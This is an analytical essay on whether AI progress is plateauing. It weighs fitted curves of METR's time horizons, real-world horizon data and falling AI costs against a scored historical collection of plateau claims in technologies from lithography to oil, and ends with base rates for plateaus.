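Base ability comes mainly from pretraining, and reasoning ability counts only for models with reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve. In this version, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Without another advance as important as reasoning, the horizon would then level off.

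Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their mean squared error. Its square root is the typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

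The single S-curve looks far better than the exponential, but the comparison is uneven because the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve with the smallest error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally at any length. When error is measured in minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the latest models. An estimate that doubles GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes is off by 4 minutes, while one that misses GPT-5's by 20% is off by 27 minutes.

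They also proved a theorem about stacked S-curves, in which total ability is the product of several logistic curves with turning points evenly spaced in time. Before the first turning point, each curve multiplies the total by a constant factor per unit of time, so the total grows exponentially. As each curve flattens, its factor drops out. With three curves in the theorem's units, the total would grow about 20-fold per unit of time at first, then 7-fold, then 2.7-fold, and could at most quadruple after the last turning point.

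This explains how a series of advances can keep growth going after each one levels off, as has happened with computer chips. But in the theorem the growth rate can only fall, while the growth rate of METR's horizons rose after 2024. The two-part model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning starts to contribute partway through, a change the theorem leaves out.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, that their two-part models had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they had no proof that base and reasoning ability multiply. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts". They wrote that whether another breakthrough would come was a question for people who know the field.

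### What the horizons did next

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. The single S-curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, and METR's figures on either side of that date were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July (tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*). Doubling those figures gives an estimated ceiling of between three and four hours.

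Models had passed the implied ceiling before the preprint appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, and Cotra gives its horizon as about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint, and even the low end of its very wide range is above the ceiling. The fitted S-curve had placed its turning point near the end of the data, as such fits tend to do.

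The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Growth from GPT-5 at the original seven-month doubling would have given a horizon of just under seven hours by then, but METR had already measured horizons above 16 hours by May. Both projections were therefore too low. The evidence so far also goes against Ge and colleagues on timing. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new METR suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons still double every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same pace as before June.

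People who expected fast growth were too cautious as well. In January 2026, Cotra's middle forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, and she withdrew it as too low within two months. Another group measures horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it had expected these to pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, a wide range because the model has nearly saturated that test too.

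### How solid are the horizons?

METR's time horizons can refute a fitted curve only if they are roughly right. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, re-estimated them in October 2026 from METR's results for 26 AI models. METR assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

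The leading models crossed that easy stretch of the scale between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably overstates the gain in ability. This doesn't support a turning point in June 2025, because the later growth came where the scale is close to even. Nguyen and Fithian also say they don't challenge the exponential pattern.

The human times are another weakness. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successful human attempts and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The doubling time could also change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains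 untested.

### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

The best case against reading too much into METR's time horizons comes from AI companies' own data. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, and Google has released similar data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Naam (2026) compared both companies' data with what the popular charts imply.

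He used 80% horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Because METR's suite had saturated, he estimated recent models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of 1 September 2026, his method gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

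METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They come with full instructions and an automatic check, and the people it timed were new to each problem, so they needed longer than an employee who knows the code. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. On that view, a large gap is expected and the growth rate is what matters. Naam's evidence on growth covers about five months.

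Naam answers three objections in an addendum: that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last could matter a great deal at the 80% success level. If 15% of the jobs employees give a model can't be done as described, the model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short jobs. How much of the gap is real would therefore depend on the share of impossible tasks.

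METR's new suite supports part of his case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But staff rated the newest designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

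Naam does not predict a plateau either. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) wrote in September that he expected extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He disputes only that this progress will run away, and he noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and he "could well be next".

| Claim | Prediction | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
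| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Horizon growth turned in June 2025 | Failed |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Reasoning gains turn in June 2026 | Open |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Growth slows in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Naam, November 2026 | Real-world horizons grow more slowly than extrapolations | Open |

Calling the curve "failed" is a little unfair to people who offered it as an alternative and not as a forecast. A fit can reveal a slowdown that has already happened, and several years of METR data would show one clearly even if every horizon were off by a factor of two. But as with life expectancy and oil, a fit can't reveal a ceiling in advance, and it can't predict whether someone will find the next advance after reasoning.

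### Falling prices, rising bills

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year, which is well above the average. An Epoch AI study from March 2025 had found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

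Cheaper hardware explains little of the fall in AI prices. Computation per dollar on AI chips improves by about 30% a year, so the remaining factor of ten must come from smaller models, better training and any cut in sellers' profits. A price cut that comes out of profit isn't technical progress, as when solar manufacturers sold panels below cost.

Spending at the frontier, by contrast, has risen, as the growth in training compute shows, and so has use. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher used almost no paid AI work in February 2026 but about $600 worth a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later sold as GPT-6 Astra.

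These trends are compatible because one is in the cost of matching last year's best model and the other is in the cost of beating it. The table shows two hypothetical extreme cases.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat top, falling cost** | | | |
| Best score | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of scoring 80 | $10 | 77 cents | 6 cents |
| **Rising top, flat cost** | | | |
| Best score | 80 | 85 | 90 |
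| Cost of scoring 80 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the best score | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |

Airliners resemble the upper case, since fares kept falling after speeds stalled. A saturated benchmark produces the same pattern, since nobody can score much above 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but anyone can try to reach that score more cheaply. The pattern would also appear if AI really had hit a limit and engineers turned to cutting costs.

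In the lower case, companies raise scores by spending more on computation. An early version of o3 did this in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, its score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. This raised the top score without lowering the cost of reaching a fixed score, so someone tracking only that cost would have missed the gain.

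In 2026, the best models have improved while the price of existing abilities has fallen. Artificial Analysis found in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, only a few months older, at about 15% of the cost per task. Falling costs show that engineers are still finding better methods, and they usually help the frontier too, because the same budget then pays for a stronger model. But they don't show how far away a ceiling is. A better warning sign would be a year in which spending on the largest models rose several-fold and a broad, unsaturated index hardly moved, even if the previous year's abilities kept getting cheaper.

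## How often the claims were right

The table summarizes the verdicts on the 62 scored claims of a plateau or slowdown from the nine fields. "Component" is short for "held for the component only", and "too early" means that five years have not yet passed.

| Claimant | Year | Measure or subject | After five years | After twenty years or to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optical lithography** | | | | |
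| Industry view | 1977 | Line width | Open | Failed |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1986 | Line width | Open | Failed |
| Maynard | 1988 | Line width | Open | Failed |
| Webre | 1990 | Line width | Open | Failed |
| Optics & Photonics News | 1991 | Line width | Open | Failed |
| Physics Today | 1991 | Line width | Open | Failed |
| Henderson | 1994 | Line width | Failed | Failed |
| Moore | 1995 | Line width | Open | Failed |
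| Derbyshire | 1998 | Optical lithography | Failed | Failed |
| Levinson | 2002 | Line width | Open | Component |
| **Computer chips** | | | | |
| Moore | 1975 | Components per chip | Component | Component |
| Moore | 1995 | Pace of density growth | Failed | Failed |
| Byte | 1997 | Transistor density | Failed | Failed |
| Industry roadmap | 1999 | Transistor density | Component | Component |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2000 | Performance of one processor | Open | Component |
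| Gelsinger | 2001 | Processor performance | Component | Component |
| Kish | 2002 | Clock speed | Held | Held |
| Kish | 2002 | Memory size | Open | Failed |
| National Academies | about 2003 | Transistor density | Open | Component |
| Kish and Li | 2005 | Miniaturization | Failed | Failed |
| Simons Foundation | 2020 | Feature size | Open | Open |
| Huang | by 2021 | Moore's law | Open | Open |
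| **Hard disks** | | | | |
| Charap and colleagues | 1997 | Density | Open | Failed |
| Thompson and Best | 2000 | Density of longitudinal recording | Open | Component |
| Thompson and Best | 2000 | Growth in density | Open | Held |
| Rosenthal | 2011 | Growth in density | Held | Held |
| Evans and colleagues | 2011 | Density | Open | Open |
| Fontana | 2012 | Growth in density | Held | Held |
| Snowmass report | 2013 | Capacity per dollar | Open | Open |
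| **Aircraft** | | | | |
| Buckingham | 1923 | Jet propulsion | Held | Failed |
| Aerodynamicists | 1935 | Speed with propellers | Open | Component |
| National Academy committee | 1940 | Weight of gas turbines | Failed | Failed |
| Lundberg | early 1960s | Supersonic airliners | Open | Held |
| **Solar panels** | | | | |
| Thin-film investors | about 2006 | Price of silicon panels | Failed | Failed |
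| 11 of 18 surveyed experts | 2008 | Panel price | Open | Failed |
| Nine modelling teams | 2014 | Yearly fall in cost | Failed | Failed |
| **Life expectancy** | | | | |
| Dublin | 1928 | Years at birth | Failed | Failed |
| Olshansky and colleagues | 1990 | Years remaining at 50 | Open | Failed |
| Olshansky and colleagues | 1990 | Years at birth | Open | Open |
| Olshansky and colleagues | 1990 | Pace of gains | Open | Held |
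| Andrade and colleagues | 2025 | Pace of gains | Too early | Open |
| **Oil production** | | | | |
| Hubbert | 1956 | United States | Open | Held |
| Hubbert | 1956 | World | Open | Open |
| **Early AI** | | | | |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Chess | Failed | Failed |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Language and patterns | Held | Held |
| ALPAC | 1966 | Unedited translation | Held | Held |
| Minsky and Papert | 1969 | One adjustable layer | Held | Held |
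| Minsky and Papert | 1969 | Several adjustable layers | Held | Failed |
| Lighthill | 1973 | General-purpose programs | Held | Held |
| Lighthill | 1973 | Reading handwriting | Held | Failed |
| AAAI panel | 1984 | The AI boom | Held | Component |
| **Deep learning** | | | | |
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning | Failed | Failed |
| Marcus | 2022 | Scaling | Too early | Failed |
| Marcus | 2024 | Language models | Too early | Failed |
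| Sutskever | November 2024 | Gains from pretraining | Too early | Failed |
| Sutskever | December 2024 | Future of pretraining | Too early | Open |
| Critics of GPT-5 | 2025 | AI in general | Too early | Failed |
| AI100 panel | 2026 | Scaling | Too early | Open |
| Ge and colleagues | 2026 | Time horizon | Too early | Failed |
| Ge and colleagues | 2026 | Gains from reasoning | Too early | Open |
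| *METR Time Horizons* | 2026 | Growth in time horizon | Too early | Open |
| Naam | 2026 | Horizon on real work | Too early | Open |

The "open" verdict on Huang's claim refers to transistor density and cost per transistor. The table omits the cost floors in solar energy models, which have no individual verdicts.

### Counting the verdicts

| Verdict | After five years | After twenty years or to date |
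|---|---|---|
| Held | 11 | 11 |
| Component | 3 | 9 |
| Failed | 11 | 30 |
| Open | 26 | 12 |
| Too early | 11 | – |

Of the 50 claims with a settled verdict in the last column, 30 failed (60%), 9 held only for the component (18%) and 11 held (22%). After five years, only 25 claims had a settled verdict, and equal numbers had held and failed.

The nine fields were chosen rather than randomly sampled, so these percentages describe only this collection. The ten lithography claims also overlap heavily, and without them the failure rate drops to 21 out of 40, or 53%.

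Several verdicts are debatable. A lenient scorer would mark the November 2024 claims of Marcus and Sutskever "component", the verdict they would have received at the end of 2025. The same scorer might leave open the 2008 solar survey, Olshansky's limit of 35 years and the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. They might also drop the thin-film investors, who made a bet rather than a statement, and accept the Snowmass report and Lighthill's claim about handwriting. With these changes, 23 of 47 claims, or 49%, would be failures.

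A strict scorer would mark Levinson wrong (if extreme ultraviolet counts as optical), as well as ALPAC (if rough translations count as useful) and Kish on clock speed (because he gave the wrong cause). Using today's evidence, the scorer would also mark Hubbert wrong on world oil and Olshansky wrong on the ceiling of 85 years. Dreyfus would be right only about hand-written rules and Hubbert only about ordinary American wells, and Minsky and Papert's theorems would be excluded because they are mathematics, not a forecast. That would make 35 failures out of 51, or 69%. The share of claims that held outright is 28% under lenient scoring and 12% under strict scoring.

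### Missed plateaus

Forecasters who expected progress to continue made large mistakes too. These are the clearest cases, including two in which progress slowed sharply without stopping.

| Measure | Who expected more | What happened | Who had warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | FAA and aircraft makers, 1960s | Airliners cruise at about the speed of 1960 | Lundberg |
| Cost of nuclear power | American forecasters, over several decades | Costs doubled or tripled | – |
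| Clock speed | Intel and the industry roadmap, 2001 | Speeds nearly stopped rising around 2005 | Gelsinger, Kish |
| Disk density | Kryder and disk makers, 2000s | Growth fell below 10% a year | Thompson and Best |
| Record female life expectancy | Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002 | Gains slowed | Olshansky |

In four of the five cases, at least one expert had described the problem in print. The software engineer Dan Luu, who followed the chip industry's roadmaps at the time, recalls that lecturers discussed the coming end of Dennard scaling in undergraduate classes. The people who planned factories and made promises to customers still missed these plateaus.

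This list is probably too short, because nobody has searched systematically for missed plateaus. They are harder to find than false alarms, which can be found through quotations, because the only evidence of a missed plateau is a measure that stopped rising.

### What separated the claims that held

Claims of slower growth held up better than claims of a ceiling. No claim that gave a figure for the ceiling, whether in microns, gigabits or years of life, held outright. Four of the eleven claims that held predicted only that growth would slow: those of Thompson and Best, Rosenthal, Fontana, and Olshansky. But some predictions of slower growth failed, including Moore's 1995 worry about factory costs and the solar modellers' projections.

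Nearly every forecaster relied on physics, so a basis in physics did little to separate accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. The lithography engineers and Charap and colleagues used correct formulas but put in numbers from the equipment of their day. Forecasters who avoided such numbers usually established a limit for only one method, as the aerodynamicists did for propellers, and another method then improved the wider measure. Thompson and Best did better because they allowed for the known ways around the limit. Lundberg's forecast, which relied on cost and noise rather than a physical limit, has held for more than sixty years.

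Narrow claims seem to have done better than broad ones, partly because of the scoring rule. Only a claim that names a part or method can earn the verdict "component", so a narrow claim has one more way to avoid failing. A precise description also helped. "Optical lithography" was a method too, but engineers could change the lenses, the resist and even the gap between lens and wafer and still be using it. They could change much less about "a propeller near the speed of sound".

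Both correct and incorrect claims of a plateau were made with a successor in sight. Levinson named extreme ultraviolet lithography and Gelsinger recommended putting several processors on one chip, and both were right about the component they expected to plateau. But X-ray lithography and thin-film solar panels also looked like ready successors, and their supporters dismissed the older method too early.

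Between the five-year and twenty-year marks, three claims went from held to failed, eleven went from open to failed, and none went from failed to held. Later events have contradicted three of the eleven claims that held at twenty years: Dreyfus on language and patterns, ALPAC on translation, and Hubbert on American oil.

### Plateaus in other technologies

Larger collections start from measured data rather than expert claims, which avoids a bias toward famous quotations. AI Impacts examined 11 data series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the length of bridge spans and the energy of particle accelerators. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average and ranged from 5 to 53.

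Fourteen of the 18 plateaus ended in further progress before the data ended. Record bridge spans stopped growing in 1937 and started again 45 years later. Lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then the record didn't change for 19 years. A forecaster who said in 1980 that light intensity had stopped increasing would have been right for 15 years.

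These series also show why it is hard to tell during a pause whether progress will resume. Marketing and innovation researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis began testing the S-curve on several industries in 2005. A later summary of their research describes many periods of no improvement followed by spurts. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then improved enough to regain it.

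*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared nine ways of forecasting the performance of 25 technologies in six markets, from lighting to car batteries. The study measured each technology by the best product on sale and withheld the last five years of data to test the forecasts. The simplest rule, which repeated the last known value, had a median error of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 27%. An exponential curve of the Moore's law type had an error of 0.45, or roughly 57%. The study's own model, which alternates sudden improvements with periods of no change, did best, with an error of 0.20.

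Over five years, a forecast of no change was better than one of steady exponential growth. These technologies had not necessarily reached a limit, because several years without improvement can be normal. In the model, the average wait between improvements ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 for incandescent bulbs, with a median of about four and a half. The test covered only one five-year window and counted only products on sale, so it missed any progress in laboratories.

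### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

A 60% failure rate is not poor compared with other technology forecasts. Most studies of those forecasts count predictions that something new would appear, so they measure how accurate the optimists were.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with later events. He found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that predictions of change did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions that things would stay the same. This second comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing plateau claims.

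In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or less in other fields. Albright suggested that computers already had steady trends in 1967 that forecasters could extend. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that they had been hugely overconfident, though he noted that in parts of their book they denied any attempt to predict.

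Two related projects checked whether forecasts got the date right as well as the event. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative methods and shorter horizons gave more accurate forecasts, and that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, but all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

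Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They had ten US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
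| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, ten years or more ahead | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between the last row and the two above it comes from differences in scoring rules. Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as correct only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 therefore had to come true between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti accepted any technology that a developed country had demonstrated by 2020, however early, and gave partial credit.

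Under the stricter rules, forecasters of new technology were wrong more than half the time, much like the people who announced plateaus. The forecasters also missed many successes. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, found that four of the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by MIT's *Technology Review* had reached sales of more than $10 billion, but so had eight technologies that the magazine had not picked. Such misses matter because a successor that nobody predicted can refute a plateau claim.

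Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It rose to 67.5%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, the superforecasters by more.

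Assuming that every trend will continue is also unreliable. Luu graded predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth almost everywhere, and found 7% correct, although admirers claim 86%. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

### A base rate for plateaus

The AI Impacts data allow a rough estimate of how often progress stops when nobody has said anything about it. Twenty-three periods of progress averaging 20 years make about 460 years of progress, and 18 plateaus began in that time:

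18 ÷ 460 = 0.039, or about 4% a year

A technology that is improving today has about an 18% chance of entering a plateau within five years, since its chance of avoiding one is 0.961⁵, or 82%. This estimate excludes brief pauses because the shortest plateau in the data lasted five years.

A claim that progress has already stopped needs a different base rate. Plateaus made up about 378 years, or 45%, of the series, so a technology picked at a random moment was almost as likely to be stalled as improving.

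The 18% figure is sensitive to which cases count as plateaus. Jeffrey Heninger, who compiled the list, identified plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. Two of the 18 plateaus come from the accelerator series, although accelerator energy never stopped growing and only slowed. Four others began between 1939 and 1945, when the war redirected research. Excluding those four lowers the five-year chance to 14%, and also excluding the accelerators lowers it to about 12%.

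The choice of series is a deeper problem. Many came from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which looked for sudden jumps, and a measure that moves in jumps is likely to have flat stretches between them. Several series track world records, which stay flat until somebody breaks them. Both kinds of series would push the estimate up. But people rarely collect decades of data on technologies that never improved much, which would push it down. Farmer and Lafond's tests also left out such technologies.

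### How far should an expert's claim move the estimate?

Suppose an expert now says that a technology will plateau within five years. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with two facts about the expert:

chance of a plateau = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate of 18%. The hit rate, h, is the share of real plateaus that the expert predicts. Among technologies that keep improving, the false-alarm rate, f, is the share that the expert says will stop. Nobody has measured h or f, so the table uses assumed values for three hypothetical experts.

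| Expert | Plateaus missed | False-alarm rate | Chance of a plateau after a claim | Chance if the expert makes no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% | 10% | 61% | 7% |
| Middling | 40% | 30% | 31% | 11% |
| Alarmist | 20% | 70% | 20% | 13% |

The alarmist misses the fewest plateaus but is the least useful, because a claim from someone who nearly always makes one carries little information.

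The false-alarm rate is the share of technologies that don't plateau but are wrongly flagged, whereas the 60% in the collection above is the share of claims that failed. If 180 of 1,000 improving technologies will plateau, the middling expert correctly flags 108 of them and wrongly flags 246 of the other 820, a false-alarm rate of 30%. Of the expert's 354 claims, 69% fail. But a claim from this expert raises the chance of a plateau from 18% to 31%, so someone whose claims usually fail can still know something about which technologies will plateau.

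The collection gives a rough idea of which expert is realistic. The ratio that matters in the formula, h ÷ f, is 7 for the careful expert, 2 for the middling one and 1.1 for the alarmist. Of the 25 claims settled at five years, 11 (44%) held, which implies a ratio of about 3.6 given the base rate of 18%. But seven of those 11 come from early AI. Without that field, 4 out of 17 held, and the ratio drops to 1.4. Both ratios are close to the middling expert's, but they leave out the 26 claims that were still open at five years.

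The formula also assumes that each new claim adds new information. If two middling experts independently reach the same view, the chance that they are right rises to 47%. With ten such experts, it exceeds 99%. But the ten lithography forecasters were far from independent, and nine of them were wrong.
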